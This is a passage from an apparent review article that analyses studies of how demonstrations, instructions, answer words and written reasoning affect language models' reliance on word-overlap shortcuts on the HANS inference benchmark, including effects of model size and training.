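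Two subcases with similar premises and opposite labels would make a better test. The demonstration could be "The artist admired the professors and the manager", which entails "The artist admired the manager". The test item could be "The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents advised the tourists". A model that copies the label of the most similar premise would mislabel the test item. BERT made this kind of mistake after McCoy and colleagues trained it on passives that all had the same label.

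The demonstrations in the restricted condition do not directly reveal the answer, but they still share HANS's vocabulary and simple sentence patterns. The longest-trained model's improvement therefore shows that it could transfer something from one HANS construction to another, but not that ordinary inference examples would have the same effect.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that newer models copy from similar examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a demonstration and a test question share many words, reasoning models often treat the two as equivalent and copy intermediate steps. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split them into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model reused the sum of 18 in a question about divisibility by 22. The model was wrong to reuse the number without deriving it, but the example is imperfect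 because 18 is also correct there. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 forces the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to have equal sums.

### Cues that researchers plant in the prompt

Researchers can test whether models pick up shortcuts from demonstrations by planting a cue that has nothing to do with the task. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the demonstrations of one label. They then added the same cue to test items with a different label. A model that relies on the cue should get those items wrong.

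The experiments used two GPT-2 models and four OPT models, prompted with four demonstrations. The datasets contained film reviews, product reviews and social media posts, and none was a natural language inference dataset. The table shows the OPT models' results averaged over the four datasets.

| Weights in the model | Accuracy without the cue | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
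| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 points | 30 points |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 points | 31 points |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 points | 30 points |
| 13 billion | 90% | 19 points | 33 points |

Accuracy fell sharply only when both the demonstrations and the test items contained the cue, so the models must have linked the cue to a label. When only the demonstrations contained it, the OPT models' accuracy changed by less than five points, and when only the test items did, it changed by less than four. In a test with eight demonstrations, including the cue in one lowered accuracy more than including it in four.

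Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Among the OPT models, the averages support this only when the shortcut is a word, and mainly because of the largest model. When the shortcut is a sentence, the drop is nearly the same at every size.

Length is a less artificial cue, because real datasets often have longer texts for one label than for another. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested five open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, including HANS and three other inference datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight from among the longest examples of one label and eight from among the shortest of the other. The models did worse on test items whose length did not fit this pattern, such as long entailment items when the entailment demonstrations were short.

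The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew stronger with more. On HANS, an average difference of about three tokens between the labels was enough to produce it. But a HANS item's length depends largely on its construction, so the longest examples of a label probably come from only a few subcases. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the demonstrations do not resemble the item, as in the Megatron-Turing test. That can't explain all of it, since the models also learned a length bias on a paraphrase dataset that does not use HANS's templates.

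Schoch and Ji used demonstrations to try to remove a length bias. They fine-tuned models on 200 examples with the bias, then put 16 new examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples cancelled the bias, while examples with the opposite pattern gave the model the opposite bias. By analogy, a prompt made up only of examples where word overlap is misleading might bias a model against predicting entailment when overlap is high, even if the hypothesis follows from the premise.

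The analogy with word overlap is loose, however. A planted sentence can be detected in a single text and is unrelated to the correct answer outside the experiment. Overlap is a relation between two texts, and in ordinary data a hypothesis with full overlap usually follows from the premise. A model may also have learned to rely on overlap before it sees the prompt, whereas it can learn what a planted sentence signals only from the demonstrations. These experiments make it likely that a prompt like A can teach or strengthen a shortcut, but they don't measure how strongly models prefer overlap when the prompt leaves the choice open.

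### Ambiguous examples and counterexamples

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured that preference with real MNLI pairs in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their prompts worked like prompt A, with 16 demonstrations. In eight, the hypothesis followed from the premise and had full overlap with it. In the other eight, it neither followed nor had full overlap. The answers were "1" and "0", with no instruction, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether the task was about entailment or overlap.

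The two rules gave opposite answers on all 1,200 test items. Half were entailment pairs without full overlap, and half were non-entailment pairs with full overlap. A model that always gives the same answer matches each rule on exactly half of these items, so a general lean towards one label cannot look like a preference for overlap, as it can on HANS.

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was only pre-trained, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. They tried several ways of steering the models towards entailment. In the counterexample condition, eight of the 16 demonstrations were pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with entailment. The rest agreed with overlap.

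| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations only | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Half replaced by counterexamples | 54.9% | 73.1% |
| Instruction describing the entailment task | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| "Entailed?" with "yes" and "no" as answers | 29.4% | 64.6% |

With ambiguous examples, davinci followed overlap 69.5% of the time. Even text-davinci-002 did so on 39.2% of the items. Counterexamples helped both models more than the instruction or the new answer words did. (Fixed explanations after each demonstration also helped both.)

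The counterexamples seem to have stopped davinci from using overlap without enabling it to use entailment instead. It followed entailment 54.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and only 50% to 55% of the time when the counterexamples targeted other features, such as hypothesis length or negation. Text-davinci-002 reached 73.1%, clearly better than guessing, although after eight counterexamples overlap fitted the demonstrations no better than chance.

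Demonstrations could also push text-davinci-002 towards overlap. When half of them favoured overlap over entailment, its agreement with entailment fell from 60.8% to 48.1%. Explicitly instructing the model to check whether every word of the second sentence occurs in the first slightly reduced how often it followed overlap, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Overlap can apparently influence a model's answers even if the model is bad at checking for it on request.

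The counterexamples may have been easier than those in HANS. The test required 600 non-entailment pairs with full overlap, but McCoy and colleagues found only 261 in MNLI's training set, so Si, Friedman and colleagues probably counted overlap more loosely or reused some pairs. A model could get about half of those 261 pairs right by noticing a negation in the premise, which wouldn't help it with HANS examples such as "The senator near the lawyer danced".

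### Choosing better examples

People can also write contrasting examples by hand. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used existing pairs of examples in which a small edit changes the correct label. Most of the wording stays the same within a pair, so word overlap usually changes little even though the label changes. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 4, 8 or 12 demonstrations from SNLI and tested it on 500 items from each of MNLI's two evaluation sets.

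Compared with random demonstrations, the edited pairs raised MNLI accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 points, or 2.0 on average. Choosing edited pairs that resembled the test item increased the average gain to 2.6. But choosing the most similar ordinary examples for each label, without any edited pairs, also raised accuracy by 1.6 points. With 500 items and an accuracy near 70%, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the extra benefit of the edits is uncertain. Fan and colleagues did not test overlap separately. Full overlap is so rare in MNLI that even a large improvement on those pairs would barely change overall accuracy.

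*Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find counterexamples automatically and applies it to two open chat models with 13 billion weights. The method looks for pairs of items that produce nearly the same internal state in the model but have different correct answers. The model must get at least one item in the pair right, which excludes many pairs that are too hard. Of the remaining pairs, the method keeps those where the model gives similar answers to both items and assigns a low probability to the correct answer it missed. The prompt then includes the missed item with its correct label and an instruction not to use biased information.

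The advantage is that nobody has to know the shortcut in advance. But if a model relies on overlap, most of the HANS items it misses would be non-entailment, so the prompt could end up with only one label. That can cause far more errors than it prevents. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight demonstrations with the same label in a task about dogs and cats, and accuracy on the other label was at most 12%. So a higher non-entailment score after adding counterexamples is convincing only if accuracy on entailment items does not fall much. Prompt C avoids the problem by including full-overlap pairs with both labels.

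Choosing demonstrations by their results on ordinary tests carries a different risk. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on MNLI and two other inference sets. With a single demonstration, an entailment example generally worked best, and a few examples often worked as well as many. If an entailment example also makes a model more likely to answer "entailment", the best prompt for MNLI could work poorly on HANS. The study did not include a separate overlap test to check this.

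### Changing the instruction and the answer words

In the most direct test on HANS, the accuracy gap between the labels persisted despite counterexamples in the prompt. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 4 to 64 HANS demonstrations, with the labels as balanced as possible, and tested it on 500 items per label. Every prompt therefore resembled prompt C, and about half of its examples contradicted the shortcut. When the prompt used an ordinary instruction and the answers "Yes" and "No", accuracy was 20 points lower on non-entailment items than on entailment items with four demonstrations, and 25 points lower with 64.

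Sun and colleagues suspect that training on many tasks teaches a model to link the inference task, word overlap and the answer "Yes". They tried to remove parts of this association by leaving out the instruction, replacing "Yes" and "No" with the arbitrary codes "A4" and "B6", or doing both. The table shows the results with 32 demonstrations, including d′ and c calculated from the two accuracies.

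| Instruction | Answers | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes / No | 86.0% | 59.3% | 72.7% | 1.32 | −0.42 |
| No | Yes / No | 82.2% | 67.2% | 74.7% | 1.37 | −0.24 |
| Yes | A4 / B6 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| No | A4 / B6 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 1.04 | −0.01 |

Replacing the answer words while keeping the instruction removed nearly all of the bias towards "entailment" and left d′ unchanged. ChatGPT's accuracy rose 15 points on non-entailment items and fell 11 points on entailment items, so it was no better at telling the two apart. Sun and colleagues interpret the smaller accuracy gap as less shortcut learning, but HANS scores alone are equally consistent with ChatGPT having a general preference for "Yes" and none for "A4".

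Arbitrary codes also have a drawback, because the model must work out what they mean from the demonstrations. With the instruction and only four examples, accuracy was 44.7%, below chance. Sun and colleagues therefore developed a mixed prompt that uses the codes throughout but gives the instruction only in the first demonstration. With four examples, it averaged 73.7% across several versions, about the same as the ordinary prompt's 72.4%.

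They report no gap for the mixed prompt with four examples, but they count a gap only when accuracy is lower on non-entailment items than on entailment items. A model that rejected too many valid hypotheses would also show no gap. Without separate scores for the two labels, readers can't tell whether the prompt removed the bias toward answering "entailment" or reversed it.

Sun and colleagues also added a sentence to the mixed prompt telling ChatGPT to consider the actual meaning and not to focus on word overlap. This hardly narrowed the gap between the labels, and with few demonstrations overall accuracy fell.

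## Written reasoning before the answer

Telling ChatGPT to consider the actual meaning hardly changed its answers. Chain-of-thought prompting goes further by making a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Worked demonstrations can prompt this, as can an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". For the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", two steps would be enough, noting that the judge pays in the premise and that the actor pays in the hypothesis.

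On HANS, Mueller and colleagues found that written reasoning can make models much more prone to the overlap shortcuts, while Yuan and colleagues concluded that it notably reduces shortcut use. Most of this conflict disappears when one counts the results for both labels, entailment and non-entailment. The rest probably comes from differences in what the reasoning contains.

A model that reasons before it answers makes two predictions in a row. If x is the prompt, r the written reasoning and y the answer, then

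p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The method can fail if the model writes poor reasoning, or if it writes good reasoning but then gives an answer that does not fit it.

### Demonstrations that describe the grammar

Mueller and colleagues added a short, hand-written grammatical description to each of their eight MNLI demonstrations. In one demonstration, the premise is about regulations that will reduce air emissions, and the hypothesis is that a lot of regulations reduce emissions. They describe "regulations" as the agent of both sentences, "emissions" as an object in both, and "reduce" as inside a clause in both, before giving the answer "Yes".

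The table compares prompts with and without these descriptions. The first two score columns are averages over the three kinds of overlap, and the last three cover only non-entailment items. Text-davinci-003 is a GPT-3.5 model trained on human feedback, Flan-PaLM is PaLM further trained on instructions, and CodeLlama is a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 further trained on code.

| Model | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
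|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56 → 99 | 82 → 2 | 86 → 0 | 76 → 0 | 85 → 6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97 | 81 → 59 | 99 → 94 | 70 → 48 | 74 → 35 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 | 98 → 84 | 86 → 48 | 88 → 38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100 | 70 → 48 | 99 → 99 | 50 → 34 | 61 → 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82 → 8 | 39 → 9 | 82 → 5 | 27 → 11 | 9 → 12 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 | 94 → 92 | 48 → 46 | 49 → 35 |
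| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 60 → 55 | 97 → 94 | 57 → 57 | 27 → 13 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 39 → 46 | 78 → 96 | 36 → 41 | 3 → 2 |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 | 99 → 91 | 78 → 51 | 27 → 11 |
| CodeLlama | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 | 96 → 100 | 56 → 89 | 55 → 47 |

The overlap shortcut does not explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's collapse, because a model that relied on it would still get the entailment items right, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 8% of them. It got 9% of the non-entailment items. If every output had been "Yes" or "No", these scores would mean that the model told the labels apart very well but reported them backwards. Much more likely, most of its outputs contained no usable answer, or it misunderstood the task. It also failed to learn the two sentence-rewriting tasks in the same study. Text-davinci-001 instead failed by answering "Yes" to nearly everything.

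Across the other eight models, average non-entailment accuracy fell from 95% to 94% on lexical overlap, from 60% to 52% on subsequences and from 48% to 24% on constituents. If the models had become more likely to answer "Yes" in general, accuracy on lexical overlap would have fallen further, so the descriptions must have affected hypotheses copied from the premise in particular.

The study's sample output shows one problem with this kind of reasoning. The premise is "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer advised the actor". The output calls the lawyer the subject of the first sentence and the actor the subject of the second, but the lawyer is the subject of both. It also swaps the two sentences' verbs, then answers "Yes". Even without these mistakes, the output would not compare who gave the advice in each sentence, which is what decides the answer. The regulations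 demonstration also lacks this comparison. It lists what the two sentences have in common and concludes that one follows from the other.

This may be why scores on constituents fell most. A perfect grammatical description of "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" would note that "actor" is the subject of "slept" in both sentences, which seems to support answering "Yes". The correct answer depends on "if", which a list of subjects, verbs and objects leaves out. Grammatical roles do provide the information needed to judge rearranged hypotheses. Flan-PaLM's lexical overlap score rose by 18 points while its entailment accuracy stayed near 100%, so the descriptions did help one model tell those items apart.

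CodeLlama's higher score on subsequences is less impressive, because the model answered "Yes" less often. Its non-entailment accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but its entailment accuracy on the same kind fell from 95% to 50%, and its balanced accuracy fell by 6 points. Text-davinci-002 moved the other way on constituents, accepting 95% of valid hypotheses, up from 64%. Its d′ fell only from 1.53 to 1.34, while c went from +0.41 to −0.98, so most of its 50-point loss on non-entailment items came from a stronger bias toward "Yes".

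Mueller and colleagues checked models' reasoning item by item on a task that turns statements into questions, but not on HANS. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", a model must move "haven't" to the front and leave "have" where it is. The demonstrations named the parts of each sentence in Python code, so a program could compare the model's analysis with the correct one and with its final answer. Models that analysed sentences correctly also tended to give answers that matched their analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across the study's code-reasoning results. This suggests that, at least on this task, the main problem is not answers that contradict correct reasoning.

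On the same task, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy on sentences like the demonstrations, but not on sentences where the first auxiliary verb was the wrong one to move. Someone who tuned a prompt on sentences of the first kind would have seen only the improvement.

### Step-by-step prompts in Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues did not prescribe a form for the reasoning. One prompt told the model to think step by step, write an analysis and choose one of three labels. Another added three randomly chosen MNLI demonstrations with analyses that GPT-4 had written.

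GPT-4's results were mixed. Without demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning raised its non-entailment accuracy on constituents from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%. Its entailment accuracy changed by at most about two points, so a general shift toward one label does not obviously explain either result. If each score comes from about 150 items, the rise is 3.7 times its standard error and the fall is 2.3 times, so the rise is almost certainly real and the fall probably is too.

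The difference may arise because a written step can spell out what "unless" or "probably" implies, which helps with constituent items. Subsequence items more often depend on parsing, and a model that misparses the premise will write the misreading as its first step and reason from it.

The results averaged over all eight models in the main test are less favourable than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The arrows point from prompts without reasoning to prompts with it.

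| Demonstrations | Kind of overlap | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lexical overlap | 77% → 75% | 68% → 74% | 73% → 74% |
| None | Subsequence | 77% → 72% | 48% → 51% | 63% → 62% |
| None | Constituent | 76% → 73% | 40% → 47% | 58% → 60% |
| Three | Lexical overlap | 92% → 85% | 55% → 58% | 74% → 71% |
| Three | Subsequence | 86% → 79% | 33% → 43% | 60% → 61% |
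| Three | Constituent | 88% → 82% | 28% → 39% | 58% → 60% |

In every row, non-entailment accuracy rose and entailment accuracy fell. Balanced accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on average without demonstrations and by 0.2 points with them.

Nearly all of the non-entailment gain without demonstrations came from one model, LLaMA2-Chat-13B. It had labelled almost every copied hypothesis "entailment", and it stopped doing so when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its average balanced accuracy fell from 57.3% to 56.5%, so it was no better at the task. The other seven models gained an average of 0.1 points on non-entailment items.

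The averages obscure large changes in individual models. With demonstrations, reasoning raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's balanced accuracy on lexical overlap from 66% to 80%, and LLaMA2-Chat-70B's from 52% to 72%. But on the same items, accuracy fell from 94% to 75% for Gemini-Pro and from 85% to 73% for Mistral-7B, both of which had handled rearranged hypotheses well without reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also tested two newer open models from Meta, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B, without demonstrations. Reasoning raised non-entailment accuracy and lowered entailment accuracy for both models on all three kinds of overlap. The biggest change was for LLaMA3-70B on constituents, where the share of false hypotheses it rejected rose from 11.1% to 71.6% and the share of valid ones it accepted fell from 83.9% to 48.5%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose much less, from 47.5% to 60.1%.

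### How far the two studies disagree

Written reasoning lowered accuracy on non-entailment items by an average of 11 points in Mueller and colleagues' test, leaving out the two models that broke down, and raised it by 7.5 points in Yuan and colleagues' test with demonstrations. The changes in balanced accuracy were closer, at −4.5 and +0.2 points. The studies differ mainly in whether reasoning pushed the models' answers toward entailment or away from it.

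| | Mueller and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the hypothesis "definitely true"? | Which of three labels fits? |
| Demonstrations | Eight from MNLI | None, or three from MNLI |
| Author of the reasoning in them | The researchers | GPT-4 |
| Content of the reasoning | Grammatical roles | Free analysis of the pair |
| HANS items per label and kind | 100 | 1,500, but probably about 150 for OpenAI's models |

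The two studies are most directly comparable on GPT-4, because both tested it with MNLI demonstrations. In Yuan and colleagues' test, its non-entailment accuracy fell with reasoning from 71.3% to 66.0% on subsequences and from 92.0% to 88.0% on constituents. In Mueller and colleagues' test, it fell by 2 points on subsequences and 14 points on constituents. Only the 14-point drop is large enough to stand out from sampling error. This drop doesn't contradict GPT-4's 14-point gain on constituents, because the gain came from a prompt without demonstrations, which Mueller and colleagues did not try on HANS.

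The models' accuracy without reasoning explains more of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues tested eight models on three kinds of overlap, giving 24 comparisons in which the prompt included demonstrations. With reasoning, accuracy on non-entailment items fell in seven of the eight cases where a model had got more than half of them right without it, and rose in 15 of the 16 cases where a model had got less than half right. Reasoning seems to have made extreme answering patterns less extreme. For example, Mueller and colleagues' version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 went from 68% to 51% on non-entailment items, while Yuan and colleagues' chat version went from 3% to 53%.

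Starting points cannot explain everything, though. Excluding GPT-3.5-Turbo, six of the non-entailment scores in Mueller and colleagues' test began below 50%, and five of them fell further. The grammatical descriptions are the most likely cause, given what they omit. The choice of labels may matter too. In one study, a model that concludes "this might be true" can answer "neutral", while in the other it must answer "Yes" or "No". Neither study tested both kinds of reasoning on the same model with everything else held fixed, so this remains an inference.

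### The same demonstrations with different explanations

A third study, *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023), did vary only the reasoning. He, Wu and colleagues gave five models eight demonstrations from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people explained each label. They compared prompts with no explanations, with the human explanations and with explanations written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote its explanations either from an instruction alone or after seeing three human examples. The tested model then had to produce an explanation as well as a label.

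Explanations that ChatGPT wrote based on human examples worked best, improving on plain demonstrations by an average of more than 6 points across eight test sets designed to expose shortcuts. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS, one of the eight, averaged over four runs with different demonstrations.

| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, instruction only | ChatGPT, after human examples |
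|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 56.0% | 51.8% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4% | 62.9% | 61.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 76.0% |

The best explanations raised HANS accuracy for all five models, by 5.4 points on average, while human explanations lowered it for four of the five. Llama 2's gain of 7.6 points is less certain than some of the others because its score with the best explanations had a spread of 8.5 points across the four runs.

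Vicuna's score on HANS depended heavily on which model wrote the explanations. It scored 74.5% with explanations by ChatGPT, 67.4% with explanations by Llama 2 and 55.5% with its own. This 19-point range is the best evidence that the content of written reasoning can determine whether it helps or harms, and it makes the difference between the results of Mueller and colleagues and those of Yuan and colleagues less surprising.

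He and colleagues also tested whether extra text alone might help. They shuffled the explanations in GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt so that each accompanied the wrong pair, and accuracy dropped below that of the plain prompt. The model was evidently using the content of the explanations.

Good explanations were short and did more than repeat the premise and hypothesis. Those that ChatGPT wrote from an instruction alone were long and led to inconsistent reasoning, and shorter versions raised the average accuracy of the three models tested with them. The human explanations often just repeated the two sentences. For a boy who peers out of an open window, the explanation is that the boy peers out of a window, "so the boy looks out the window". Models that saw such explanations produced similar ones. He et al. measured this copying on a test of negation, not on HANS, but it could easily do harm on HANS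 because joining the premise to the hypothesis with "so" gives a fluent sentence whether or not the hypothesis follows, especially if both contain the same words.

One serious gap is that He and colleagues do not split the HANS scores by label or by kind of overlap. Part of the gain could therefore come from a weaker bias toward one label, since reasoning in the other two studies often raised accuracy on one label and lowered it on the other.

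### Errors in the written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues read the models' reasoning and describe three types of error. The first is distraction, in which the model focuses on irrelevant material. When the researchers put "red is red" several times before a premise, one model analysed the repetitions and overlooked the premise itself. The second is disguised comprehension, in which the model replaces what the premise says with something similar. The third is logical fallacy, in which the model oversimplifies an inference, for example by taking "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" to mean that the judge knew the lawyer.

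In one example of disguised comprehension, the premise is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The managers introduced the bankers". In the premise, the doctors made the introduction. The model restates it as some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers. This moves "that" from before "believed" to after it, which turns the words shared with the hypothesis into a separate clause. The model then writes that the managers may have introduced the bankers, and concludes that the hypothesis is true. Even if the restatement were correct, this conclusion would be wrong, because a hypothesis that is merely possible does not follow from the premise.

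In another case, Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical", a reason very close to the overlap shortcut. But a few chosen examples cannot show how common each error is, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

Yuan and colleagues also scored the reasoning automatically. A separate inference model compared every pair of steps, and a chain of thought failed if any pair had a contradiction probability above one third. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's chains of thought on lexical overlap non-entailment items were consistent, although it answered all of those items correctly. The low score is probably due to a flaw in the measure, so it is poor evidence of confused reasoning. A good analysis of a swapped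 pair has to state that in the premise the judge paid the actor and in the hypothesis the actor paid the judge. If the inference model treats both statements as GPT-4's own claims, it may well score them as a contradiction.

### Models trained to reason at length

All of these results come from models that were prompted to reason. Many newer models learn during training to work through a problem at length before they answer. No published test seems to report these models' results for each kind of HANS overlap and each label separately, so it is unknown whether they still accept copied hypotheses too readily.

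*Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to reason specifically about inference. For each pair, the model writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning. Training then raises the probability of answers that earned more reward than the rest of the group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This method doesn't require anyone to write example explanations, so the researchers could train on ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool existing systems.

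The reported gains are consistent on ordinary tests and on several difficult ones, including HANS. The 32-billion-weight model beat the best published results on 7 of 11 difficult test sets. These gains came from fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about what a prompt can do. The method also does not guarantee sound reasoning, because a model can earn the reward for a correct label that it reached by matching words. Training on pairs where matching words gives the wrong label should make that strategy earn the reward less often, which is a good reason to use ANLI.

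In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested sentence comprehension in models closer to those in everyday use. They compared DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with versions that reason at length, using questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Each sentence had a counterpart with the same grammar but a more plausible meaning. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six, and the models' advantage on the plausible sentences grew as clauses were added.

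Extended reasoning raised accuracy, but the model still sometimes chose the plausible reading over the grammatical one, would not report an implausible event, or kept reconsidering the sentence. The higher accuracy is encouraging because many lexical overlap and subsequence items also require working out who did what. However, Madhusudan and colleagues tested a different shortcut. They did not vary how many words the question shared with the sentence, and in HANS the wrong reading is as plausible as the right one.

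## Model size and training

The same prompt can help one model and harm another, so its effect must depend partly on the model. Studies disagree about whether larger models resist the overlap shortcuts better. The Megatron-Turing researchers found that GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, never did significantly better than chance on HANS, however many demonstrations they gave it. Their own model, about 350 times larger, did much better and improved as its pre-training went on. Yuan and colleagues, however, report that larger versions of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat rely more on shortcuts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that training data and training methods explain more than size does.

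The Megatron-Turing result is stronger evidence about the effect of training length than about the effect of model size. GPT-2 and the 530-billion-weight model were trained on different text, so they differ in more than size. The researchers also compared same-sized versions of the large model, saved at different points in pre-training.

### The LLaMA2-Chat models by label

Splitting the scores by label gives a different view of the claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Each cell below shows the percentage of entailment items answered correctly, then the percentage for non-entailment items. The last column averages balanced accuracy over the three kinds of overlap.

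| Weights | Demonstrations | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 76.9 / 40.0 | 72.8 / 46.4 | 60.6 / 25.4 | 53.7 |
| 13 billion | None | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 57.3 |
| 70 billion | None | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 | 56.0 |
| 7 billion | Three | 66.5 / 75.3 | 53.3 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 33.1 | 57.3 |
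| 13 billion | Three | 97.5 / 48.5 | 87.3 / 12.4 | 92.4 / 12.1 | 58.4 |
| 70 billion | Three | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 | 51.3 |

Without demonstrations, average accuracy on non-entailment items falls from 37% for the smallest model to 16% for the middle one, then rises to 43% for the largest. With three demonstrations, it falls steadily with model size, from 56% to 24% to 3%, while accuracy on entailment items rises from 59% to 92% to nearly 100%. Larger models answered "entailment" more often, which accounts for most of this pattern.

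The smallest model's 56% does not indicate robustness. On constituents, it accepted 67% of the false hypotheses and 56% of the true ones, which is worse than guessing. It scored only 40.2% on ordinary MNLI items. Without demonstrations, it also predicted "neutral" too often on those items, a bias that raises the non-entailment score on HANS.

The 70-billion-weight model almost always answered "entailment", but its few rejections were mostly right. If each score covers 1,500 items, it rejected about 125 false hypotheses and 9 true ones over the three kinds. It could therefore partly distinguish false hypotheses from true ones, but its extreme bias toward "entailment" hid most of this ability. Its non-entailment accuracy was 43% without demonstrations, so the collapse is specific to this model with this prompt. Yuan and colleagues report results with other demonstrations only for GPT-3.5-Turbo,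 and a different choice might have changed the ranking of the LLaMA2-Chat sizes. The ranking did change when the demonstrations included written reasoning, with the largest model reaching the highest balanced accuracy, 64%, against 55% for the smallest and 53% for the middle one.

Larger models may still be more sensitive to accidental patterns in a prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, describes demonstrations about bets in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one lost. Small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones picked up the false pattern and consistently got the test items wrong. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, concludes from such results that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they learn more from their demonstrations. That would explain why three examples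 affected the largest LLaMA2-Chat model so much. But when Schoch and Ji planted a length cue in HANS demonstrations, OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights showed no consistent relation between size and how strongly they followed it.

### Llama 3 without demonstrations

Yuan and colleagues report that the reverse pattern persists in Llama 3, the next generation, on the non-entailment items for subsequences and constituents. They tested two instruction-tuned versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, without demonstrations. The arrows below point from the smaller version to the larger.

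| Kind of overlap | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 84.3 → 94.3 | 89.2 → 96.8 | 86.8 → 95.6 | 2.24 → 3.43 |
| Subsequence | 88.3 → 99.7 | 48.3 → 39.9 | 68.3 → 69.8 | 1.15 → 2.49 |
| Constituent | 79.0 → 83.9 | 40.1 → 11.1 | 59.6 → 47.5 | 0.56 → −0.23 |

The larger model was clearly better on lexical overlap. On subsequences, it scored lower on non-entailment items but gained more than that on entailment items, so the drop reflects a stronger tendency to answer "entailment". Only the constituent result supports the claim of reverse scaling. On constituent items, the larger model answered "entailment" for 89% of the clauses that do not follow and 84% of those that do, and its balanced accuracy was 12 points lower than the smaller model's. It seems to have ignored words such as "unless" and "probably" more often. It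 is unknown whether demonstrations would have corrected this.

### Base models trained on the same amount of text

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of model sizes. It compares Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same number of tokens. These were base models, which had been pre-trained but not trained further on instructions or conversation. HANS accuracy was poor without demonstrations and much better with even one. It rose with model size, both for Llama and for three Mistral models.

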